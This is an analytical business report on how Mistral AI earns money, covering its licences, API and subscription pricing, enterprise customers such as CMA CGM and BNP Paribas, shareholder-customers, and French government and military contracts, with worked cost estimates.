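This rule protects Mistral's API business. Under Apache 2.0, any cloud company can sell access to Large 3 and keep all the money. It can also undercut Mistral, because it has no training costs to recover.

Mistral has changed which models it gives away. *Model weights*, a Mistral documentation page from October 2025, lists Mistral Large under a research licence. Two months later, the company released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, giving up any licence income from what was then its largest model. It reclaimed the hosting companies' share of that income with Large 4.

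Mistral's pricing page contradicts some of these licences. On it, Mistral describes open-weight models as Apache-licensed "for research/individual use" and tells companies that commercial deployments require a Mistral licence. Apache 2.0 has no such restriction, and Le Recul also questions the wording. A company that relied on the page could buy a licence for Large 3 that it doesn't need.

### Why pay for a free model?

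Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) that customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries ask above all for "business continuity". They worry that a supplier could cut off their access to a closed model. But customers can get this protection by downloading Mistral's model weights, often for free, so Mistral has to charge for something else.

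Mistral can charge for a guarantee. The modified MIT licence supplies the model "as is", with no warranty, and rules out claims against Mistral if something goes wrong. A bank may not accept those terms for software that its staff or customers depend on. Mistral's Enterprise plan includes dedicated support and a custom service-level agreement, which typically promises a certain level of availability and a maximum time to respond to faults. The plan also includes audit logs, which record who did what, and single sign-on, which lets employees use their existing company login.

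Running a large model also takes equipment and skill. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, and its standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to documentation that Cornelißen cites. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four B200 or B300 chips. A company without such a cluster has to buy one, rent one, or pay someone else to run the model.

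Mistral's engineers install updates for customers who use its servers, but a company that runs its own copy has to install each new version itself. Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make cyberattacks easier, and it plans to tighten the model's safeguards over several months.

### How each product earns money

Mistral groups its products into the Vibe assistant, the Studio developer platform, the Forge training service, and cloud services that include hosted models and reserved chips. The table covers all of these sources of income except reserved chips, which are a separate business with much higher capital costs. Mistral doesn't publish its contract terms or costs, so the last two columns are inferences from how each product works.

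| Source | Who pays | How the price is set | Does the income recur? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-premises licence | Large organisations | Individual quote | Yes, if the licence has a fixed term and the customer renews | Support staff |
| API | Developers and companies | Per token, page, minute or call | Only while use continues | Chips and electricity |
| Vibe | Individuals and companies | Per user per month, or by quote | Yes, until the customer cancels | Chips and electricity |
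| Studio tools | Developers and companies | Per call, in addition to tokens | Only while use continues | Computing and outside services |
| Forge | Large organisations | Individual quote | Only if the customer trains again | Engineers and chips |
| Engineers' time | Large organisations | Individual quote | Usually project by project | Salaries |
| Cloud marketplaces | The cloud company's customers | Usually per token | Only while use continues | The cloud company's share |

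An on-premises licence may be the most profitable of these, because another copy of a trained model costs Mistral almost nothing and the customer pays for the chips and electricity. Under the modified MIT licence, Mistral alone decides whether to grant a commercial licence, so it can charge a large bank more than a mid-sized manufacturer for the same weights.

### API prices

Mistral bills most API use by the token, which averages about three-quarters of a word in English. Input and output have separate prices.

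| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | $0.70 | $2.10 | October 2026 |
| Large 3 | $0.50 | $1.50 | November 2026 |
| Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | $7.50 | June 2026 |
| Codestral | $0.30 | $0.90 | June 2026 |
| Ministral 3 14B | $0.20 | $0.20 | June 2026 |

The November page gives its price only for "Mistral Large", but the figures match the June price of Large 3.

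Medium costs more than either Large model because it uses all of its 128 billion parameters for every token, while Large 4 uses only about 50 billion of its trillion. Medium therefore needs about 2.5 times as much computation per token as Large 4. Its prices are 2.1 times as high for input and 3.6 times as high for output.

Customers can pay less than these prices. Mistral halves the price of batch jobs, high-volume work that doesn't need an immediate answer. It also takes up to 90% off the input price for text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions, because the system can store part of the earlier calculation.

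Mistral charges for some services by the page, minute or search. In June, it charged $2 per 1,000 pages for OCR 3, which extracts text from scanned documents, and $0.003 a minute for transcribing recorded speech. A web search by an AI agent cost 3 cents, the same as 60,000 input tokens with Large 3.

Token prices have fallen quickly. Large 3 costs 75% less than Large 2, according to Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs*. Large 4's list price was $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output when the preview opened on 6 October, and Mistral had cut it roughly in half by the end of the month. After a 75% cut, Mistral earns the same amount only if customers use four times as many tokens. Customers also pay less for each task when a model uses fewer tokens, though Mistral's cost falls too. Mistral reports that the final version of Large 4 used 30% fewer output tokens than the preview on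 a coding test.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer processes 100,000 claims a month. Each claim is ten pages long, or about 6,000 words (8,000 tokens), and the insurer wants a 500-token summary of each. The model reads 800 million tokens a month and writes 50 million.

The insurer could instead run Large 3 on its own servers. Mistral says one "node" of Nvidia H200 chips is enough, which usually means one server with eight chips. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* offers two H200s for $10, presumably per hour. At that rate, eight would cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month running continuously.

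| Option | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3 through the API | 800 × $0.50 + 50 × $1.50 | $475 |
| The same, as a batch job | Half of $475 | $238 |
| Medium 3.5 through the API | 800 × $1.50 + 50 × $7.50 | $1,575 |
| Large 3 on eight rented chips | $40 × 730 hours | $29,200 |

The rented server costs 61 times as much as the API. To break even, the insurer would need to process about 6.1 million claims a month, so the server would have to handle around 20,000 tokens a second, day and night. Renting would still cost more than the API with a smaller model. Hugging Face runs Small 4 on only two H200s, which costs $7,300 a month.

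Renting the server only when needed would help more. At 5,000 tokens a second, the month's claims would take 47 hours and cost about $1,900, or four times the API price. An insurer that bought its own server couldn't save money this way, because it would already have paid for the chips. Rent is only a rough guide to the cost of ownership, which also includes electricity and staff but not a rental company's profit.

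If the claims are scans, the insurer first has to turn them into text. OCR 3 costs $2 per 1,000 pages, so converting the million pages would cost $2,000, more than four times the bill for summarising them.

Spheron, which rents out chips and benefits when companies self-host, found that self-hosting became cheaper than the APIs for OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at between 16 million and 108 million tokens a day. The insurer uses 28 million, so it might save money by replacing one of those models with one on its own servers. Self-hosting becomes cheaper than Large 3's API only at about 1.7 billion tokens a day.

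At Mistral's prices, few companies would run Large 3 themselves to save money. They are more likely to do it because they can't or won't send their data to an outside supplier. These customers care less about price, which helps Mistral sell them support and engineering.

The example also shows how little revenue ordinary document processing brings in. The insurer would pay Mistral $5,700 a year, while Mistral's large customers were each paying an average of up to $4 million a year in January. At the insurer's rate, a customer would have to process about 70 million claims a month to spend $4 million a year.

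AI agents can produce much larger bills because they read files, write code, test it and try again. Large 4 costs an average of $2.06 per task on benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Cornelißen. A company with 1,000 programmers who gave it ten such tasks each per working day would pay about $430,000 a month, or more than $5 million a year. Everyday tasks may be easier and cheaper than those in the benchmarks. A customer paying Mistral millions a year is probably either using agents on a large scale or buying much more than tokens.

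### Le Chat becomes Vibe

Mistral's subscribers pay for an assistant that it launched as Le Chat, a competitor to ChatGPT. Mistral renamed the assistant Vibe on 28 May 2026 in *Vibe gets to work* (2026). Vibe was previously the name of its coding tool, as heise online's *Mistral's chatbot is now called "Vibe" and gains new capabilities* notes. One subscription now covers both programming and office work, such as research and drafting documents. Mistral moved individual and team accounts first and gave enterprise customers six months to switch.

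| Plan | Price before tax | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited messages, searches and coding |
| Pro | $14.99 a month | Higher limits, all-day coding and some API credit |
| Student | $5.99 a month | Pro at a discount |
| Team | $24.99 per user a month | Shared workspace and more storage |
| Enterprise | By quote | Custom models, private deployment and audit logs |

Teams that pay annually get a lower price of $19.99 per user a month, according to TechRadar's *Mistral Vibe review*. For Germany, heise online lists Pro at €17.99 and Team at €29.99. These prices equal €14.99 and €24.99 plus 20% value-added tax, the French rate.

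Subscriptions are the most predictable income on the list, but Mistral would need 5.6 million Pro subscribers to earn $1 billion a year from that plan alone. Selling to companies would raise revenue faster. An employer with 10,000 staff on the Team plan would pay $3 million a year at list price, although a company of that size would normally negotiate an Enterprise contract.

A flat fee also leaves Mistral with the cost of heavy use. A programmer running several coding agents could use more computing than the subscription pays for, so Mistral caps usage and sells extra credit to customers who reach the caps. Free users bring in no money, but some later pay or recommend the product to their employers.

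Mistral doesn't price coding separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its subscription revenue comes from programmers. Revenue from Studio is similarly hard to separate. Developers use Studio to build, test and manage AI applications. They can start on a free plan, and they pay mainly for the tokens and tools their applications use. Large companies can also buy an enterprise version of the API with higher limits, premium support and control over the region where Mistral processes their data. Studio may be worth more to Mistral as a way to keep customers than as a product, since moving an application elsewhere takes work even when the model is open.

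### Custom models and engineers

Forge is Mistral's service for organisations that want to train a model on their own data. A general model's training data contains little about a manufacturer's internal part numbers or a bank's procedures, but a company can train the model further on that information. Mistral offers Forge customers the same training environment it used for Large 4.

Mistral doesn't list a price for Forge. AI Tools Atlas' *Mistral Forge Pricing & Plans 2026*, a page in a software directory, describes a single plan sold by individual quote, with professional services and dedicated support included. The customer can also negotiate to own the trained weights. This option appeals to companies worried about depending on a supplier, but it makes Mistral's future income less secure, because the customer can keep using the finished model without paying for more training. Mistral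 gets repeat business if the customer wants to retrain on new data or move to a newer base model.

Simple customisation is cheap by comparison. In June, Mistral charged $1 per million tokens to train a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud", plus $2 a month to store it. Training one on 100 million tokens would cost $100. Forge customers pay for a much larger job and for people with the expertise to do it.

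Mistral also sells the time of engineers, who work with customers to find uses for its models, connect them to the customer's data and software, and make the result reliable enough for daily use. Mistral has no public price for this work, and the fee may be part of a larger contract that also covers licences and computing. In that case, engineering revenue is hard even to define, because Mistral could discount the engineers' time to sell the licence, or discount the licence to sell the engineers' time.

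### Sales through other companies' clouds

Many large companies already buy computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and adding a model to an existing account is easier than approving a new supplier. Mistral has deals with those three and IBM, and Burton and Maini report that its models are also on Snowflake and Outscale, a French cloud provider. Microsoft offers Mistral's Large 3 and Large 4 through Foundry, its marketplace for AI models.

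The cloud company supplies the chips and usually handles billing, so these sales cost Mistral little. In return, Mistral gives up part of the price and some direct contact with the customer. It hasn't disclosed what share of the price it keeps. That share could be zero for Large 3, because the Apache licence lets cloud companies host the model without a deal. Mistral has a stronger negotiating position with Large 4, because its licence requires cloud companies to get Mistral's permission to host the model commercially.

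Mistral now also resells other developers' models alongside its own on its cloud service, so it can earn money from customers who prefer a competitor's open model for some tasks.

### Is Mistral partly a consultancy?

The missing revenue split matters most for engineering services, because investors usually value consulting revenue less highly than software revenue. A consultancy has to hire more people to do more work, so its costs rise with its sales, while a software company can sell the same product to another customer at little extra cost.

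Mistral resembles a consultancy in some respects. It sells Forge, on-premises systems and engineers' time by individual quote, and the work each customer needs may not be reusable for others. Its website has had a section on its "delivery methodology", a term more typical of consulting firms than software companies. Its most distinctive customers are also the most likely to need help, because a bank or manufacturer that runs AI on its own machines can't just open an account and start using it.

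Mistral AI describes itself as a supplier of a "full stack", meaning models, the computers that run them and the products that use them. It also presents customer work as part of developing its models. Companies in finance, manufacturing, shipping and other industries helped it train Large 4, using the tools it sells through Forge. If a project for one bank improves a model that every other customer uses, part of the project's cost is research. This argument is reasonable, but Mistral hasn't published anything that shows how much of its project work it reuses.

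Other firms can also do some of the work. Booz Allen, a US consultancy that tested Large 4, said it could tailor the model to its own clients' needs. Mistral would earn less from such a project but wouldn't have to hire anyone for it.

A rough estimate puts the upper limit of Mistral's engineering business at $120 million a year. This assumes that 300 of its more than 1,000 employees are engineers on customer projects, and that Mistral bills $2,000 a day for each of them, 200 days a year, or $400,000 per engineer. That would have been 30% of the January run rate of $400 million, enough to make Mistral a substantial consulting business, but only 12% of the $1 billion target for December.

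Engineering is therefore unlikely to produce most of the growth that Mistral forecast for 2026. To book €1 billion that year, Mistral would need $460 million to $500 million of one-off sales on top of its recurring revenue, and engineering could not easily supply that much. If each engineer brought in $400,000 a year, Mistral would need 1,150 to 1,250 engineers on customer projects all year, which is about as many people as it employs.

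## Which companies buy from Mistral, and what are their contracts worth?

Mistral's best-known corporate customers are large European companies such as the shipping group CMA CGM, the bank BNP Paribas and the aircraft maker Airbus. Few disclose what they pay. The main exception is CMA CGM, which put €100 million into a five-year partnership with Mistral in April 2025. If all of it goes to Mistral in equal yearly payments, that is €20 million a year, about 6% of Mistral's January 2026 run rate. CMA CGM and BNP Paribas also own shares in Mistral, as does ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines.

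### What counts as a customer

Mistral had more than 100 large corporate customers in February 2026, according to PYMNTS, and more than 125 by September. Neither figure includes every paying customer. Mistral AI used the second for "global enterprises" whose most important AI projects it supports, though Landauro and Howcroft refer to "more than 125 customers". That figure presumably leaves out startups, subscribers to the Vibe assistant and developers who pay by the token.

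Mistral hasn't published how much a company has to spend to count as a customer, or whether a trial project is enough. It's also unclear whether the total includes ministries, or companies that use Mistral's models through Amazon or Microsoft and may have no contract with Mistral.

The nearest thing to a public list is Mistral AI's *Customers*, which had 42 entries in November 2026.

| Sector, as Mistral labels it | Entries | Examples |
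|---|---|---|
| Technology and software | 13 | ASML, Capgemini, Cisco, SAP |
| Public sector | 9 | European Patent Office |
| Financial services | 8 | AXA, Belfius, BNP Paribas, HSBC |
| Manufacturing | 4 | Airbus, BMW, Ericsson, Stellantis |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 3 | Mars, Pierre Fabre |
| Energy | 2 | TotalEnergies, Veolia |
| Transport and logistics | 2 | CMA CGM, SNCF |
| Education | 1 | University of Groningen |

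Some of these companies are not ordinary customers. IBM and Snowflake offer Mistral's models to their own clients. BigDataCorp, a data company, uses the models through Amazon's Bedrock marketplace, so it probably pays Amazon. Pretto, a French mortgage broker, and Knowunity, which makes a study app, are too small to be among the "global enterprises". At least two-thirds of the 125 don't appear on the page.

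Without the public bodies and the university, 32 companies remain. Fourteen have their headquarters in France (counting Airbus, which is based in Toulouse), nine elsewhere in Europe, and most of the other nine in the United States.

Mistral's contracts were less European than this list. In September 2025, roughly half of its €1.4 billion in total contracts came from within the EU, according to Gulf Times' *Mistral emerges as last best hope for Europe AI contender*, a Bloomberg story. About €700 million therefore came from outside the EU, some of it possibly from Britain and Switzerland. The same story describes Mistral as lacking big international customers, which seems inconsistent with that figure unless the money came from governments, technology partners or many mid-sized deals. London-based HSBC signed in December 2025. In September 2026, finance chief Johan Bergqvist told Reuters that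 Mistral's customer base was growing particularly in Asia and North America.

### CMA CGM

CMA CGM is one of the world's largest shipping companies. It also owns CEVA Logistics and a French media group that includes the news channel BFM TV. Rodolphe Saadé, whose family owns the company, is its chairman and chief executive.

Mistral's partnership with the shipping company CMA CGM involves €100 million, but it isn't clear that this is the price of a contract. CMA CGM (2025) described a five-year partnership "supported by a €100 million investment". Sifted's *Mistral inks €100m deal with French shipping giant CMA CGM* (2025) called it a contract that would boost Mistral's revenue, and ActuIA's *CMA CGM and Mistral AI* valued the agreement at €100 million over five years. Reuters' *Shipping giant CMA CGM and French AI startup target customer service* (2025) called it a "100 million euro partnership"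 that brings CMA CGM's AI spending to €500 million.

€20 million a year is best treated as an upper estimate of what CMA CGM pays Mistral, because an "investment" in AI could also include CMA CGM's own staff, computers and training. Most of the money probably goes to Mistral, since the partnership consists mainly of Mistral's people and software. Payments may have started lower, as Mistral's team at CMA CGM has grown. Sifted counted six Mistral employees there in April 2025, and CMA CGM's *AI Now Summit* (2026) put the number at around twenty in May 2026.

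Twenty engineers would cost CMA CGM $8 million a year at the $400,000 per engineer assumed earlier for Mistral's project work. That is about a third of the €20 million (about $23.6 million at the late-2025 exchange rate).

Usage charges are probably a small part of the rest. CMA CGM handles more than 54 million customer requests a year. If a model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 300 for each request, the year's requests would cost about $78,000 at Mistral Large 3's API prices. AI agents that look up shipments and check documents would use many more tokens, but even ten times as many would cost less than $1 million.

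The largest deployment is an assistant called MAIA. On 1 June 2026, CMA CGM began rolling out a new version, built with Mistral, that it planned to extend to nearly 80,000 employees. That is about half the group's staff, which Mistral AI's *CMA CGM streamlines global maritime operations with Mistral* (2026) puts at more than 155,000. For 80,000 people, $23.6 million a year is about $25 per person a month, almost exactly the list price of Mistral's Team subscription. CMA CGM also gets engineers and custom software for that money, so it seems to have negotiated a reasonable price.

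Other uses include releasing cargo, processing shipping documents and checking facts for journalists. CMA CGM counts more than 55 AI projects and 200 possible uses across the group, but these totals include work with other suppliers. The company has a partnership with Google, and its staff widely use Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

Neither company has published measured results. When they announced the deal, Saadé said individual projects should take six to 12 months at most and would shorten response times for staff who handle a million emails a week, according to the business site Verdict. He declined to set a target for return on investment. The first projects would have been due by mid-2026, so CMA CGM could have compared response times before and after them.

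### BNP Paribas and HSBC

BNP Paribas has worked with Mistral since 2023 and signed its first group-wide contract in 2024. In May 2026, it renewed the partnership for three years and expanded it beyond models to include software and joint research, according to BNP Paribas (2026). Neither company gave a value for the deal. The renewal is better evidence that Mistral's products are useful than the first contract was, because the bank already had two years' experience with them.

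BNP Paribas separates its finished projects from its experiments more clearly than most Mistral customers do. Since January 2026, its online bank, Hello bank!, has used generative AI in the latest version of HelloïZ, a virtual assistant for more than a million clients. BNP Paribas uses several tools for searching internal documents and is testing others in advanced pilots or earlier experiments. An employee assistant was due in 2026. The bank is also developing tools to help check clients' identities, and wants to run them on its own premises because the data is sensitive.

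BNP Paribas was interested in Mistral from the start partly because its models could be used on-premises. When the bank announced the first agreement, it described Mistral's approach as well suited to highly regulated institutions. In June 2025, it opened an internal platform that gives all its businesses access to language models on the group's own infrastructure (BNP Paribas, 2025). If the bank pays Mistral a fixed licence fee, the bank's million HelloïZ users bring Mistral no extra revenue.

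A shared platform also makes it easier to replace Mistral. BNP Paribas follows what it calls a multi-model approach, choosing models by performance, data sensitivity and geography. If another supplier's model is better at a task, the bank may be able to switch to it without rebuilding its applications.

HSBC signed a multi-year agreement on 1 December 2025 for access to Mistral's commercial models, including future ones, which the bank runs on its own systems. HSBC planned to add them to an AI platform that its staff already used worldwide, for tasks such as translation, analysing loan documents and writing to clients. Possible later uses included checks for fraud and money laundering. The announcement does not give a price or the number of employees who would have access.

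HSBC has since made a larger public commitment to a competitor, Google Cloud. In June 2026, it announced a multi-year partnership that it expected to produce more than 200 new uses of AI within two years. HSBC (2026) planned to prioritize projects with an estimated benefit of more than $100 million. It gave no comparable estimate for its work with Mistral, which suggests that Mistral has a smaller, or at least less developed, part in the bank's plans.

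### The manufacturers

ASML's agreement with Mistral is the hardest to value as a sale. The companies announced a "long-term collaboration agreement" on 9 September 2025, together with ASML's €1.3 billion investment. According to ASML (2025), the purpose was to "explore" using AI in its products, research and operations.

Gulf Times reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, and Mensch had discussed using AI in ASML's metrology systems, which check silicon wafers for errors and contamination. Seven months later, Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) listed more ordinary first uses: AI agents that look for software faults, analysis of machine logs to find the cause of problems, and automated technical documentation. In *Financial performance*, part of ASML's 2025 annual report, finance chief Roger Dassen gives software coding as the main reason for choosing Mistral's model.

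ASML (2025) doesn't give a figure for the company's purchases from Mistral, though it reports €4.4 billion of purchases from Carl Zeiss SMT, a German lens maker in which ASML has a 24.9% interest. A contract the size of CMA CGM's would be easy to miss in ASML's accounts, since €20 million a year would equal 0.4% of the €4.7 billion that ASML spent on research and development in 2025.

Airbus and BMW announced agreements with Mistral in late May 2026, around the time of its first conference in Paris. According to Travolution's *Airbus partners with Mistral AI to deploy sovereign AI*, Airbus is licensing all of Mistral's products and gets direct access to Mistral's researchers and some influence over what they develop next. The first projects include writing technical documents, helping engineers with testing and certification, and simulating aircraft parts. Airbus also plans military uses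 on its own premises (Airbus, 2026).

BMW's agreement is narrower, covering vehicle development and especially crash simulation, where AI could help engineers learn from the company's earlier simulations. Quartz (2026) reported that the companies disclosed no financial terms for either deal. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* described Mistral's concrete industrial contracts as "sparse" despite the famous names. That criticism was fair in May, because both manufacturers' projects had barely begun.

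Less is known about Stellantis, an older customer that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep. Gulf Times named it, along with BNP Paribas and CMA CGM, as one of the companies behind the €1.4 billion of contracts in September 2025, but didn't give Stellantis's share.

| Company | Main agreement | Extent of use in 2026 | Published value | Mistral shareholder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA CGM | Five years from April 2025 | Assistant for nearly 80,000 staff, rolling out from June | €100 million | Yes |
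| BNP Paribas | Three-year renewal, May 2026 | Assistant for over a million clients, internal tools, pilots | None | Yes |
| HSBC | Multi-year, December 2025 | Models for the bank's internal AI platform | None | Not known to be |
| ASML | "Long-term", September 2025 | First uses in software, logs and documents | None | Yes |
| Airbus | May 2026 | Licences for all products, first projects under way | None | Not known to be |
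| BMW | May 2026 | Crash simulation and vehicle development | None | Not known to be |
| Stellantis | By September 2025 | Unclear | None | Not known to be |

Only CMA CGM and BNP Paribas have clearly moved from trials to large-scale use. HSBC may have too, but its announcement mostly describes plans.

None of the seven has published a measured result. The clearest result from another large company is for Cisco, the US network equipment maker. Mistral AI says an AI agent lets Cisco's customer team prepare renewal proposals in 20% less time. The team has more than 25,000 members, so the saving could be large. But the figure comes from Mistral, the seller, which doesn't say how long a proposal used to take, how many proposals the comparison covered or how much the agent cost.

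### Average contract size

In January 2026, the average large customer was paying at most $4 million a year, half the average that the December target implies. The increase in customers can't explain much of the planned growth. If Mistral was on track in August 2026, its run rate had risen by at least $320 million since January. If 25 new customers each paid the old average of $4 million, they would have added $100 million, and the original 100 would have had to add the other $220 million by raising their average spending to $6.2 million. If the original customers' spending had stayed flat, each new customer would have had to pay almost $13 million a year.

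Mistral had €1.4 billion of contracts in September 2025. If they ran for five years on average, like CMA CGM's, they were worth €280 million a year, close to the €300 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) that Mistral reported that month. This match is weak evidence that the ARR included contracts Mistral hadn't started billing, because the average length could be different. If it were three years, like BNP Paribas's renewal, the same contracts would be worth €467 million a year, far more than the reported ARR.

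### Dependence on a few accounts

CMA CGM pays several times the average if the whole €100 million goes to Mistral.

| CMA CGM's €20 million a year as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| Mistral's ARR in September 2025 (€300 million) | 6.7% |
| Its run rate in January 2026 ($400 million) | 5.9% |
| Its ARR target for December 2026 ($1 billion) | 2.3% |

The CMA CGM contract mattered much more to Mistral when the companies signed it than it did by 2026. It was worth about $22 million a year at the exchange rate Reuters used, more than Mistral's entire run rate of $20 million in January 2025. To meet its target, Mistral needs to add an average of $55 million to its run rate every month, so losing the contract would set it back about two weeks.

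Mistral could still depend heavily on customers of this size. Seventeen of them would account for the entire January run rate. The $4 million average doesn't rule this out, because very different sets of customers can have the same average.

| 100 customers paying $400 million in total | Largest customer's share | Top ten's share |
|---|---|---|
| All pay $4 million | 1% | 10% |
| Ten pay $23.6 million, ninety pay $1.8 million | 6% | 59% |
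| One pays $100 million, 99 pay $3 million | 25% | 32% |

These examples are invented, but the middle one is probably closest to the truth. CMA CGM pays about six times the average, and it is unlikely to be the only large account, since Airbus, HSBC and BNP Paribas are all big enough to spend as much. The other customers must pay less on average, and many companies that are still trying out Mistral's models probably pay well under $1 million.

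The three cases also carry different risks. In the first, losing one customer would barely affect Mistral's revenue. In the second, losing one large customer would cut revenue by 6%, but several could leave together if, for example, a competitor released a much better model that European companies could run themselves. In the third, Mistral could lose a quarter of its revenue because of one company's budget decision.

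Outsiders would need to know the size of Mistral's largest accounts to tell these cases apart. International accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, although they don't have to name the customer. Mistral isn't listed, so customers and lenders may have to wait for a stock market filing to see such a figure. The answer could change by then, because Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure. Once the service starts, Microsoft could be a far larger customer than any company in the table.

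### Customers who own shares

At least five of the 42 customers listed on Mistral's website also own part of Mistral: ASML, BNP Paribas, CMA CGM, the Belgian bank Belfius and the state of Luxembourg. CMA CGM invested in Mistral's first funding round in June 2023. Sifted reports that Saadé backed Mistral through Zebox Ventures, a fund CMA CGM finances entirely. BNP Paribas invested through its corporate and investment banking division, one of the two divisions at the centre of the renewed partnership.

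ASML and CMA CGM, two of the first five buyers to commit to future computing capacity from Mistral, are also shareholders in the company. A third buyer, the French state institution Caisse des Dépôts, co-owns the investment bank Bpifrance, which also has shares in Mistral. The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* argues that orders from investors reveal less about the open market than orders from buyers with no stake in the seller.

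A shareholder can have a financial reason to buy from Mistral that has little to do with the product. ASML owned 11.1% of Mistral at the end of 2025. To value that stake, it used the prices of similar companies, which ranged from 13.7 to 108.9 times their revenue. If ASML bought an extra €10 million of services a year and investors valued Mistral at 13.7 times its revenue, Mistral's value would rise by €137 million and ASML's stake by about €15 million, more than the extra amount it spent that year. The stake would gain more than one year's extra spending at any multiple above about nine.

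The incentive is weaker than it looks in this example. ASML can't realize the gain until it sells shares, but it has to pay for the services. A five-year commitment at €10 million a year costs €50 million, so the multiple would have to exceed 45 for the stake to gain more than that. ASML also made €9.6 billion in profit in 2025 and has little reason to risk its reputation for a few million euros. Still, the example shows why investors in Mistral's next round should value revenue from existing shareholders more cautiously.

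In September 2025, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies also objected that ASML could have used Mistral's AI without buying shares in the company, as thousands of large companies do with AI from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and others. They thought ASML mainly wanted to support a European AI industry. If they are right, ASML's purchases may reflect European politics more than the quality of Mistral's models.

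Fouquet rejected this in *ASML CEO*, an interview with the newspaper FD. He said ASML would never let its own or its customers' data leave the company, so it needed a partner willing to adapt a model to ASML's needs, which was already Mistral's business model. He also argued that ASML should share in the gain if the collaboration made Mistral more valuable. *The Mistral deal* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Fouquet told the Financial Times ASML hadn't picked Mistral for being European. Van Gerven, a Dutch technology editor, thought this mattered little, because strengthening Europe's technology was good business for ASML anyway.

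Fouquet's argument explains why ASML chose Mistral better than it explains the investment. Airbus has access to Mistral's researchers and can influence its plans through a licence agreement, apparently without owning shares. HSBC also keeps its models in-house, and there is no sign that it needed a stake to do so.

The timing of CMA CGM's and ASML's investments gives little support to the claim that industrial customers invest because they use the product. CMA CGM first invested in June 2023, three months before Mistral released its first model, and ASML invested on the day it announced an agreement to explore possible uses. Both invested in a product they expected to need. BNP Paribas supports the claim better, because it renewed and widened its contract after two years of use, although it was already a shareholder by the September 2026 funding round and may have been one when it renewed.

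Sales to shareholders are probably a minority of Mistral's revenue. If ASML and BNP Paribas each paid as much as CMA CGM, the three would spend €60 million a year, or about 18% of the January run rate and 7% of the December target. The share could be higher if either pays much more, but the three would have to average about €57 million each a year to reach half of the January run rate.

HSBC, BMW, Airbus and Stellantis are more useful evidence of demand, since none is among the investors Mistral named in September 2026. Their contracts are still an imperfect test of the open market. According to Gulf Times, French president Emmanuel Macron has directly encouraged large French companies to work with Mistral, and that pressure could influence companies that aren't investors.

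## What do governments and armed forces buy from Mistral?

Mensch told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026, citing figures from memory, that public buyers provide about 20% of Mistral's software revenue and French public buyers about 10%. If nearly all of Mistral's sales in January were software, those shares would be worth about $80 million and $40 million a year at that month's run rate. Hardly any of the known deals have a published price, and some are trials or declarations of intent.

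| Buyer | Status | Date | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| French armed forces | Three-year framework agreement | December 2025 | None |
| French central government | Trial of an AI assistant | December 2025 to June 2026 | Up to €129,849 from one ministry |
| France Travail, the state employment service | Customer | By May 2026 | None |
| French universities | Trial | February 2026 | None |
| Luxembourg | Framework contracts | By May 2026 | None |
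| France and Germany, with SAP | Plan for a binding agreement | Expected by mid-2026 | None |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Plan for a collaboration | August 2026 | "Hundreds of millions of Euros" |

### The French armed forces

Mistral's work with the French military began in March 2025 with a declaration of intent. The Ministère des Armées says its AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with the company to prepare closer strategic ties. At the same event, the minister announced €15 million for a defence institute at École Polytechnique, but the ministry's account doesn't give a value for the memorandum.

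The purchasing contract came nine months later. The ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*, which summarises the ministry's press release.

The French armed forces ministry's agreement with Mistral covers the armed forces and all the ministry's directorates and services. It also covers affiliated public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). All of these bodies can use Mistral's models, software and services, and Defense Mirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) adds that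 they get access to its scientists and engineers. The models run on France's own infrastructure, and the ministry can have them trained further on defence data, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

AMIAD oversees the agreement. Under the agency's founding rules, published by the Ministère des Armées, its director reports to an executive committee, chaired by the minister, that sets the ministry's AI strategy. Mistral therefore has a sponsor close to the top of the ministry, but its military sales also depend heavily on one agency's priorities.

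Some of the work is research with AMIAD. In April 2026, Mistral (2026) said the subjects included robotics, embedded systems and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The two were also developing industrial versions of some products for the French military. Research projects usually end, so payments for them would be less likely to recur than licence fees.

Mistral doesn't ask for a say in how the armed forces use its products. Mensch told the inquiry that a company lacks the democratic legitimacy to restrict how the armed forces use its tools, and that its duty is to advise on how reliable they are. He was answering a question about Anthropic, which had fallen out with the US defence department over such restrictions. Mistral's position may appeal to a military buyer that wants full control.

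### Why the agreement isn't revenue

A framework agreement is a public purchasing contract that sets the terms for later orders. It doesn't have to guarantee any spending. Its main benefit to a supplier is speed, because a body such as the hydrographic service can order without running a new competition.

For example, a framework agreement might have a ceiling of €90 million over three years and no minimum. The supplier earns nothing by signing it, even if newspapers call it a €90 million contract. If the buyer then orders a one-year licence for €6 million, the supplier books €6 million of sales over that year. The buyer can spend up to €84 million more under the agreement but doesn't have to.

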